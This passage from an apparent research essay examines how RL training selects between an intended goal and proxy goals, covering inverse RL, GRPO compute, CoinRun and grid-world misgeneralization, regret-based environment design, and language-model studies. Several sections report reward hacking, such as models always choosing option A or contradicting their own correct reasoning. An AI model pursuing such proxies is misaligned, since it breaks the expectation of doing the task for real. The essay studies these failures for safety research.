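Researchers have studied a closely related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent and tries to work out which reward function it is maximising. Usually more than one reward function fits what the agent does, and watching it repeat the same behaviour does not rule any of them out.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever that does not lengthen the trip. The observer already knows what the agent does from every starting point, so watching it longer in the same grid adds no information. Moving the walls can show that the agent values y. Another layout can show that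 it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which partly reveals how much it values each.

Some ambiguity remains in any environment, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state does not change what an agent prefers. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. The example of x and y shows experimental unidentifiability, where the reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment but not in those observed so far.

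An observer who can design environments freely needs few of them to remove the experimental kind. Amin and Singh's method first finds the states that the agent values most and least. It offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs in each environment, and keeps the winners to find the best state and the losers to find the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the gamble's probabilities, the observer can narrow down the values of all the states at once. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/h, where d is the number of states and h is the desired precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The one exception is an agent that values all states equally, because it might do anything.

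The choice of environments still matters when the observer has less freedom. In an experiment on 10-by-10 grids, Amin and Singh could change only the walls. The agent valued one square at 10, five squares at 1, and the rest at 0. With a single maze, every method they tried misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5. When an algorithm chose mazes for what they would reveal, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random reached only about 0.97, and its progress appeared to stall. Amin and Singh suggest that the random mazes may have already revealed all that typical mazes could. Even new environments may therefore add little information if they resemble the old ones in the respects that matter.

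*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes how each piece of evidence leaves a *feasible set*, which contains all the reward functions that fit it. Combining several pieces leaves only the functions common to all their sets. A repeated observation has the same feasible set as the original, so it rules out no further reward functions.

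*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that unlimited data has the same problem if it all comes from one source. If two reward functions lead to the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This is harmless if an application only needs behaviour on which the candidates agree, but they may disagree about a new environment. For a broad class of data, Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned in one environment can be almost unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences in another. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. They conclude that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

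Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two environments are enough to recover a reward function. They consider experts who share a reward function and mostly choose good actions, with some deliberate variety. Observing one expert leaves one unknown number for each state. Observing two leaves twice as many, but their shared reward function gives linear equations connecting the unknowns. With S states, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1, meaning it contains 2S − 1 independent constraints. If the experts act in identical environments and discount future rewards equally, the two halves of the matrix are the same and its rank is only S. For 100 states, that gives 100 independent constraints when 199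 are needed, and adding experts in the same environment does not help.

Sometimes even varied environments are not enough. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can reveal the full reward function if the environment includes something that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, such as the weather in some models. An agent might value sunshine highly, but if it can never affect the weather, this preference never affects what it does. Reward in training has the same limitation. If no training episode lets a system influence some outcome, a goal that adds a preference about that outcome can match the intended goal in every episode.

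### Inferring a goal and producing one

The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning is limited because an observer tries to discover a goal that already exists, while training helps create one. The expert's reward function stays fixed as the observer moves the expert from maze to maze. A system in training changes after each update, and the order of the mazes may affect what it becomes. It may not end up with any single goal.

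An observer can also learn about a model's goals from differences in behaviour that have no effect on reward. Suppose two routes to a gold coin are equally short, and one passes a gold cup. If a model always takes the route past the cup, an observer has reason to suspect that it wants more than coins. Both routes earn the same reward, so training does not discourage the preference. Developers might therefore detect a proxy in an environment where training cannot remove it, and would need a different environment or reward to correct it.

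The small number of environments in Amin and Singh's result does not carry over to training either, because they assume an agent that already behaves optimally, so a single choice can rule out half of the remaining candidates. Training has to change the system's behaviour through many small updates, which in the two-policy model takes about 460 separating episodes for one pair of goals. A few well-chosen environments may make two goals earn different rewards, but a developer still needs enough compute for training to select between them.

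## How much of a run's compute carries information about goals

The most common way to train language models with RL is to compare a model's attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets the same score, the comparison cannot favour any goal, however much compute the attempts used. Even when the scores differ, the difference may have nothing to do with goals.

### Group-relative updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version of the policy-gradient loop. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same prompt, often eight, and each reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each attempt's *advantage*:

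Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

In the earlier example of two successes in eight attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the update multiplies the gradient by about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure, instead of 0.75 and −0.25. If all eight attempts get the same score, the advantages are zero, and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prompts with no correct attempt also contribute nothing under several related algorithms.

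Such a prompt can still change the model slightly, because many training recipes also penalise drift from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined training on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The drift penalty dominated the updates, so they mainly held the model near its starting point. The penalty may help preserve whatever goal the model began with, but it does not reward one goal over another.

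The chance of getting both outcomes in a group depends on how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p and makes N attempts, the chance is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

A group of eight attempts has an over 99% chance of including both successes and failures when the success rate p is 50%, but only about an 8% chance when p is 1%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Knapsack RL* that at a 1% success rate, the model needs about 100 attempts on average to produce both outcomes, and 229 for a 90% chance of doing so. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model without worked examples in its prompt solved only 0.08% of a set of school maths problems. A 200-step run would have used 6,400 groups of attempts, and only about 40 would have had any effect through reward.

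### Reward variance and exploration

Many developers score answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They usually judge this model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the right order. But a model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the answers nearly the same score.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward variance* as the variance of the reward across the current model's possible answers to a prompt, weighted by their probability. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independent attempts. The paper shows that when reward variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat around the current model, so small changes to the weights barely affect the expected reward.

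Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the bound tenfold, whatever the reward model's accuracy. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small update steps, which real training only approximates.

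In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model to represent people's true preferences. They trained five other reward models to imitate it, using different mixtures of answers, and built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing any ranking. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did.

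Across these experiments, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the increase in true reward. This correlation is negative partly because the comparison included only a few reward models, one of which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. Some imperfect reward models initially worked better than the true reward, but their benefits levelled off sooner and could eventually reverse.

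These results concern how fast reward rises, but they are also relevant to selection between goals, because reward variance depends on the model as well as the scoring. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can work well for one starting policy but train another arbitrarily slowly. An answer that the model almost never gives adds almost nothing to the variance, even if it would earn a very different reward from the other answers.

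Reward can select between goals in a separating episode only if the current model's behavior varies between attempts. Suppose a model gets 1 more reward for ignoring a distant gold cup in a room, but heads for the cup 99% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has only about an 8% chance of including one that ignores the cup. The amount of *exploration*, or variety in what the model tries, therefore limits how strongly reward can select between goals.

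Mixed rewards are not sufficient either. Suppose four of eight attempts head for the cup and four ignore it, and four of the eight succeed. If three of the successes ignored the cup, the update favours ignoring it. If only two did, the update favours neither behaviour, although the reward variance is exactly the same. The covariance between behaviour and reward captures the difference:

Cov(z, R) = average of zR − (average of z × average of R)

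Here z is 1 for an attempt that ignores the cup and 0 for any other, and R is the reward. The covariance is 3/8 − 1/4 = 0.125 in the first case and 2/8 − 1/4 = 0 in the second. When a model attempts a maths or coding problem several times, most differences in reward presumably come from skill or luck rather than the model's goals.

### A batch of 8,000 attempts

Suppose a developer trains on a batch of 1,000 prompts with eight attempts each. The model passes every attempt on 700 prompts, fails every attempt on 150, and has mixed results on the other 150. Three of the mixed prompts distinguish between two particular goals, and the model's attempts at them include behaviour that fits each goal. The 1,200 attempts on mixed prompts, 15% of the total, produce a reward gradient. Only 24 of those attempts, 0.3% of the total, bear on the choice between the two goals.

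Suppose also that seven of the prompts the model always fails would separate the goals if it sometimes succeeded on them by acting on the intended goal. Ten prompts could then separate the goals, making the separating share, α, 1%, but only three of them are useful given the model's current behaviour. The table shows several ways to roughly double the compute.

| Change | Total attempts | Attempts that bear on the choice |
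|---|---|---|
| Add 1,000 prompts from the same source | 16,000 | About 48 |
| Add 1,000 prompts, of which 50 separate the goals and draw both behaviours | 16,000 | 424 |
| Make 16 attempts at every prompt | 16,000 | About 86 |
| Add 1,000 groups of attempts at prompts the model has already solved | 16,000 | 24 |
| Use a model with twice as many parameters | 8,000 | 24 |
| Let the model write answers twice as long | 8,000 | 24 |

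The third row is based on an assumed 5% chance that the model succeeds on each attempt at the seven failed prompts. Eight more attempts at one of these prompts have a 34% chance of producing at least one success, so on average about 2.4 of the seven become useful. The three original prompts also get eight more attempts each, which makes the comparison between behaviours less noisy without adding new situations.

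The last two rows assume that the model behaves the same way on these prompts as before. A larger model, or one that reasons for longer, might solve some of the failed prompts, which could make more of them useful. It might also start to succeed on every attempt at the mixed prompts, which would leave fewer useful prompts. The number can therefore rise or fall, but the additional arithmetic alone doesn't change it.

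### Prompts without a learning signal in practice

Real training runs also use much of their compute on groups of attempts that all get the same score. Li and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on maths problems in batches of 256 prompts, with eight attempts at each. The share of attempts that contributed a reward gradient never reached 60% and fell to about 20% by the 1,000th update. At first the model failed all eight attempts on most prompts, and later it succeeded on all eight for a growing number of prompts. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) also found a sharp drop in useful prompts after a certain number of steps.

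In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software tools and found that only around 20% of prompts gave a learning signal. Once a model had succeeded on every attempt at a prompt, the probability that it would do so again on the next pass through the data was above 80% for single requests and above 90% for longer conversations. Repeating solved prompts therefore mostly wastes compute, even for teaching skills.

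Developers can avoid much of this waste. Li and colleagues raised the share of useful attempts by 20–40% by moving attempts from solved prompts to hard ones, which received as many as 93 attempts each. They estimate that dividing attempts equally would take about twice the compute to reach similar scores. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which covers training at a scale of hundreds of billions of parameters, reports that widening exploration cut the rate of uniform groups by 17%. After further changes, including to the rewards, only about 5% of groups remained uniform. Changing the rewards gives different scores to some attempts that used to score the same, but the new differences may not relate to goals.

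A model can receive a signal and still learn little from it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that prompts in its hardest-to-learn group contributed to about 2.1 update steps per run on average, compared with about 5.3 for easy prompts. But 35 of 156 hardest-to-learn prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt, and the model still improved slowly on them.

Performance on a fixed set of problems also tends to level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the following curve to runs that make repeated passes over the same maths problems:

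gain in pass rate = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B controls how quickly performance rises. When B is about 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and closely followed a curve fitted to its first half.

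The ceiling depends on the model and the training setup as well as the problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it by using a larger model, allowing longer answers, and no longer repeating prompts that the model passed at least 90% of the time. A larger model and longer answers are therefore useful for teaching skills, even if they add no separating episodes. The curve measures success on new problems of the same kind, so it could level off whether the model had learned the intended goal or a proxy.

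Making more attempts at each problem also has a limit. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained on a fixed set of 6,000 fairly easy maths problems and found gains up to 512 attempts per problem, but none beyond that up to 2,048. With only 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and 512 led to overfitting. On harder problems, more attempts helped the model find rare solutions, but beyond a certain number, the extra compute mostly went to problems it hardly ever solved.

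Together, the studies of uniform groups suggest that about 20% to 95% of attempts produce a reward gradient, depending on the method and the stage of training. The share that bears on a choice between two goals is this percentage multiplied by the fraction of those attempts whose rewards separate the goals, which none of these studies measures. If that fraction were one in a thousand, total compute would be about 1,000 to 5,000 times the relevant compute. Allocating attempts better can recover most of the compute lost to uniform groups, but it won't necessarily make the attempts that do produce a gradient more informative about goals.

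Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 relative to pretraining. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If the model passes 99% of the time, the verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. This limited information has to shape the model's skills as well as its goals.

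### What total compute can show

Total compute still sets an upper limit on selection, because every attempt uses compute and a run cannot have more separating episodes than attempts. The million-episode run from the background section can contain at most a million of them, however carefully the developer chooses its environments. In the log-odds model, overcoming odds of 100 to 1 took about 460 separating episodes, which a run of only 100 episodes could not supply. A larger run could, but only if enough of its episodes were separating.

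The largest runs now leave a lot of room under that limit. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. For a later coding model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes 20 times more RL on the same pretrained model and says that post-training as a whole used more compute than pretraining. These figures don't show how many different situations the runs contained or which goals their rewards could separate.

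Compute has a practical advantage for regulators and other outsiders, because they can partly observe the chips, electricity and time it depends on. Unlike a separating share, it also requires no list of possible goals. Such a list may omit the most dangerous proxy because nobody has thought of it.

Even so, outside estimates of compute are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes in its cost calculations that RL uses between 5% and 20% of a chip's peak speed, so the number of operations the same chips perform in the same time could differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI has also cautioned that public data on RL scaling are thin, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

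Developers usually keep their compute totals secret. In a rare exception, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes RL. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned against relying on 10²⁶ operations as a regulatory threshold, because it could miss some highly capable models. Compute is an even less direct measure of a model's goals than of its capabilities.

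### What a developer could measure instead

The easiest alternative is the share of prompts whose attempts receive different rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) formally defines this share, which a developer can compute from ordinary training records. If every attempt at a prompt receives the same reward, a group-relative update on that prompt cannot favour one goal over another. The share is therefore an upper limit for every pair of goals, including pairs nobody has listed. Counting distinct prompts as well as groups would help, because a run could get most of its mixed results from the same few situations.

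The size of the reward differences sets a further limit. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a drift penalty, the gradient from a prompt is no larger than Mσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and M bounds how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. Neither limit separates reward differences due to goals from those due to skill, so a run could have mixed rewards on every prompt and still not distinguish between two goals.

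The covariance between behaviour and reward is more informative when a developer already suspects a particular proxy. A second model could label whether each attempt shows the suspected behaviour, such as writing a special case to pass a test. The developer would then calculate whether attempts with that behaviour earn more or less reward than the other attempts in the same group. This method depends on accurate labels, and it can't measure anything if the model being trained never shows the behaviour.

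A developer could also estimate the separating share directly. It would instruct one copy of the model to pursue the intended goal and another to pursue the proxy, then have both attempt the same random sample of training tasks. If their rewards differed on 10 of 1,000 tasks, the share would be about 1%. If they differed on none, the developer could be 95% confident that the share was below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 separating episodes in a run of a million. Lowering that limit to 460 would require a sample of about 6,500 tasks. Each task would need several attempts to distinguish a real difference from luck. A model instructed to pursue a goal may also act differently from one that has it.

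Finally, developers can test the trained model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to a proposal to base shared limits on pretraining performance by calling for a combination of measures, including tests of a model's capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring. Such tests examine the result of training, however it was produced. But a behavioural test can reveal a proxy goal only in situations where that goal and the intended one would lead the model to act differently.

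## Experiments that vary separating episodes and training length

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in RL. The researchers trained agents on video games where a proxy goal earned as much reward as the intended one, then tested the agents' behaviour in modified games where the proxy earned less. They also mixed a few separating levels into training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used much smaller shares of these levels and trained for longer. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether more training can make up for a shortage of separating episodes.

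### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. A program generates levels with varied layouts, but Langosco and colleagues always put the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level were therefore the same thing throughout training, which lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels.

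The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Since an agent can hit the coin by accident, the researchers calculated how often agents would miss it if it were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, so the coin still had some influence on them.

It is hard to say exactly which proxy the agents had learned, because two parts of the system apparently learned different ones from the same episodes. The training algorithm, a policy-gradient method called PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and it made no clear difference whether a coin was visible. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the end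 wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. This suggests that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to expect reward at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. The smallest share they tried was 2%, or about 2,000 levels, and even this greatly reduced the failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that this share prevented the failure, which is a slight overstatement because larger shares reduced the failure further. The amount of training was the same each time, so the difference came from what the levels contained.

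### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted their corner, dish and keys mazes from three of these games. In the dish maze, touching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches a dish without cheese on it earns nothing.

For each world, the researchers wrote one program that generates levels where the proxy does little or no harm and another that generates mostly separating levels. They mixed levels from the two programs to train agents with separating shares from 0.001% to 10%, and used shares of 0% and 100% for comparison.

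Their ordinary training method was *domain randomization*, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. In each cycle, 256 copies of the agent played newly generated levels for 128 steps each, and PPO made five passes over the resulting 32,768 steps. Agents in the two cheese worlds trained for 200 million steps, or about 6,100 cycles, and those in the keys world trained for 400 million steps. The researchers then tested each agent on 256 levels from the separating generator.

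In the corner world and the keys world, agents pursued the proxy unless about 10% of training levels were separating, while in the dish world about 1% was enough to prevent this. If each copy of the agent played one new level per cycle, a run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels, so 1% was about 16,000 separating levels and 10% was about 160,000.

A low score on separating levels could also mean that an agent was bad at unfamiliar mazes. To rule this out, the researchers checked whether agents still scored well on non-separating levels. They did in both the cheese worlds and the keys world, whatever share of their training levels were separating, except for agents in the keys world that had trained only on separating levels and so had never seen a maze with few keys.

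The researchers also measured how well agents pursued the proxy in separating levels, and found that agents that scored poorly were still capable but were pursuing something else. Where agents did badly at reaching the cheese, they did well at reaching the corner or the dish. In the keys world, the researchers counted the keys that the mouse carried, because more than three are useless when there are only three chests. The agents that scored poorly tended to carry more keys.

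The 1% figure for the dish world depends partly on how the agent sees the maze. Its input is a stack of binary grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The main experiments repeated the dish's position in six identical grids to make the proxy more prominent and the failure clearer. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a small share of separating episodes. Adding grids made training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. The rewards and levels stayed the same, so the share of separating episodes that training needs also depends on how easily the agent learns each goal.

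### Training for longer

The researchers tested longer training in the dish world, where ordinary training had done best. They extended ordinary training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps and tested the agents every 100 million. With a separating share of 0.1%, agents still pursued the dish after 200 million steps, but this failure gradually faded with further training. At lower shares, extra training had diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, these agents did worse on separating levels than agents trained for 200 million steps with most regret-based methods, which are designed to find such levels.

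The table estimates how many separating levels each run contained, again assuming one new level per copy of the agent per cycle.

| Separating share | Separating levels in 200 million steps | Separating levels in 1,500 million steps | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 16,000 | About 120,000 | Mostly pursues the cheese by 200 million steps |
| 0.1% | About 1,600 | About 12,000 | Pursues the dish at 200 million steps, then gradually stops |
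| 0.01% | About 160 | About 1,200 | Still worse at 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods at 200 million |
| 0.001% | About 16 | About 120 | Same as for 0.01% |

Given these estimates, the results are roughly what one would expect if the outcome depended on the total number of separating levels, however many other levels came in between. At a share of 0.01%, even the longest run had only about 1,200 separating levels, fewer than the 1,600 that were not enough at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the longest run had about 12,000, close to the 16,000 that were enough at 1%.

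If so, ordinary training at 0.01% would need about 20 billion steps, a hundred times the original run, to match the result at 1%. Given the diminishing returns, learning could instead stall before then, and none of the runs was long enough to show which would happen.

The result supports the idea that a large amount of extra compute can make up for a small separating share, as long as the share is above zero. But it comes from one small world and only three training runs per setting. The runs also kept generating new levels, so they do not show what happens when a developer trains for longer on a fixed set of levels.

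### How regret-based training finds separating levels

Regret-based *unsupervised environment design* changes which levels the agent trains on as it learns. An algorithm called the adversary looks for levels where the agent earns much less than it could. The simpler of the two methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), alternates between searching and training:

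1. It generates new levels from the same distribution as ordinary training. The agent plays them but does not learn from them.
2. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and adds the levels with the highest regret to a store of 4,096, replacing those with lower regret.
3. It trains the agent on levels from the store, mostly those with high regret, and updates their regret estimates.

On average, the method runs two search cycles for each training cycle.

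Suppose the mouse always heads for the corner. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere give it high regret, so they go into the store. The mouse trains on these levels repeatedly until it learns to go to the cheese. Its regret on them then falls, and other levels replace them. The adversary can thus make separating levels far more common in training than they are in the generator.

The other method, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels), also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on. It applies 12 small random edits to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese or the dish, so they could produce many similar levels from one rare separating level but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

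Calculating regret requires knowing the highest possible score in each level. The researchers found this score in two ways. The practical way is to use the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. The other is to calculate the true maximum, either from the shortest path to the cheese or by comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests. This exact method is not available for most real tasks, but it shows what a better estimate could achieve.

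Regret-based methods usually needed a much smaller share of separating levels than ordinary training to avoid the failure. In the corner world, all of them avoided it at a 1% share, but ordinary training did not. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. At that share in the cheese worlds, the generator produces only about 16 separating levels over the whole run. These were enough because the method stored the few it found, copied them and trained on them.

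The researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in a single maze. Agents trained with a more advanced method or a larger share of separating episodes reached it in more of those positions, but some of these agents still missed it in some.

In the cheese worlds, an ordinary run took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. A regret-based run with the same number of steps took about 80 minutes, because the adversary also has to test levels that the agent doesn't train on. Ordinary training for 1,500 million steps would take about five hours at the speed of the 40-minute run. At low shares, most regret-based methods therefore did better than this longer ordinary training in about a quarter of the computing time.

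### The guarantee for regret-based training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of regret-based training avoids goal misgeneralization. Let a policy's *worst-case regret* be the most it loses in any single level. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Theorem 2 guarantees that this policy's average score in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The proof is short:

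average regret in deployment ≤ worst-case regret ≤ lowest possible worst-case regret + ε = ε

The first step holds because an average cannot be larger than the largest value in it. The second step is the assumption about training. The last step holds because a single policy can behave optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.

Unlike the result for ordinary training, Theorem 2 does not depend on the separating share. If ε is no greater than C, regret-based training that meets the theorem's condition also cannot settle on a policy that keeps a good average score by pursuing the proxy in only some separating levels, because such a policy has a worst-case regret of more than C.

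The theorem does not establish how much compute it takes to find such a policy, or whether a given algorithm will find one. It also assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels. If the adversary falls short by δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

Hidden information weakens the guarantee further. If two levels look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can have zero regret in both. The adversary may then keep choosing these levels, even though the agent cannot improve on them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stagnate this way even when the agent could still improve on other levels. They propose an algorithm that lets the agent keep learning on those other levels.

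### Where regret-based training can fail

The guarantee covers only deployment levels that the adversary could have chosen in training. On other levels, the agent may need expert help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved performance. But when the method relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had made mistakes. The researchers found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case a misplaced coin would not have registered as unusual.

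Regret-based training also requires correct rewards in separating levels, and it could make faulty rewards more harmful. For example, in the pandas task that Zhang and colleagues audited, the highest score is 1 but the average over eight attempts was 0.25, so the practical estimate of its regret would be high. An adversary would then select the task repeatedly, and training would reinforce copying the project's warning word for word.

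Even with correct rewards, the method can fail if regret is estimated poorly. In the keys world, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate. Separating levels there have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score by chance. The estimate therefore set the best possible score too low, which made these levels seem to have little regret. Copying levels apparently made ACCEL's results worse, because the faulty estimates led it to copy the wrong ones. ACCEL succeeded when it used exact regret.

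In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that current methods of estimating regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate identified such levels better and improved agents' overall performance. It might also help in the keys world, but they studied general capability rather than competing goals.

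Choosing levels just because the agent scores badly on them is a poor substitute for choosing them by regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner world, mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese made up around 80% of the adversary's store for most separating shares, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents learned almost nothing and performed poorly even on ordinary levels. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an unsolvable maze.

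### Creating separating levels from none

One version of ACCEL could create separating levels through its edits. It made 11 usual edits and then a last one that moved the cheese to a random position. In the keys world, the last edit instead chose at random whether keys or chests would be scarce. This version filled its store with separating levels and prevented the failure even when the generator produced no separating levels.

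The researchers also tested a version whose last edit made a separating level only as often as the generator did. It was less robust than the main version, because editing a separating level usually turned it back into an ordinary one. A third version, which sometimes skipped this last kind of edit, performed between the other two, about as expected.

The successful version shows that training can include separating episodes even when the generator produces none. The additional computation helped because it created new situations, but someone had to choose to let the edits move the cheese. An editor that only moved walls would never have created a maze where the cheese and the corner were in different places.

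The kind of separating level also matters. In another test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese within a small square around the corner in the separating levels, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did badly at every size of square they tried. Regret-based methods made the separating levels more common in training, which in some cases was enough to avoid the failure.

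Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a larger maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner in every training level. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Once the region included more than a few squares, most levels would have separated the cheese from the exact corner. These levels did much less to separate it from the top-right area in general, which may explain why the agents still headed there.

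### From grid worlds to language models

These experiments show that changing a small share of training levels can change which goal an agent pursues, even when the algorithm, network and number of steps stay the same. They do not show what share a language model would need. The grid-world agents start with random weights and have to learn everything about mice and cheese from rewards. A language model has already learned about a wide range of goals before RL begins, and it usually receives written instructions. This may make the intended goal easier to learn, but it also makes more proxies available. Researchers also cannot generate every situation a language model might face, as they can for a 13-by-13 maze.

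The closest language-model equivalent of the original CoinRun experiment uses multiple-choice questions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 maths questions where the correct answer was always option A. Solving the problem and choosing A always earned the same reward, so the separating share was zero. The researchers then tested the models on new questions with the options in random order.

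Many models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 94% of the time and was only 31% accurate, compared with 82% after training with shuffled options. Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. Qwen2.5 3B did this on about 66% of the test questions, according to a second model that judged the reasoning. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems, although they had trained on the same questions with the same rewards.

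Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. About three-quarters of the questions now had a correct answer other than A, so they separated the two goals. Qwen2.5 3B almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning. But in two of three runs, a smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. This test had only 50 questions, so the figure is imprecise, but it suggests that a proxy can persist outside the domain where separating episodes correct it.

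*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varies the share of separating examples used to train language models. In the training tasks, a superficial cue in the prompt often coincided with the need for a search tool. When at least 80% of the examples with the cue required a search, models learned to search whenever they saw the cue, even on maths problems. At 70% or less, this habit largely disappeared. The share of counterexamples needed to prevent most of the habit was therefore between about 20% and 30%, much higher than in the grid worlds.

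One reason may be that an unnecessary search reduces the reward only slightly if the model still answers correctly. If so, the counterexamples would separate the two goals only weakly. Adding an explicit reward for searching only when necessary almost eliminated unnecessary searches without reducing accuracy.

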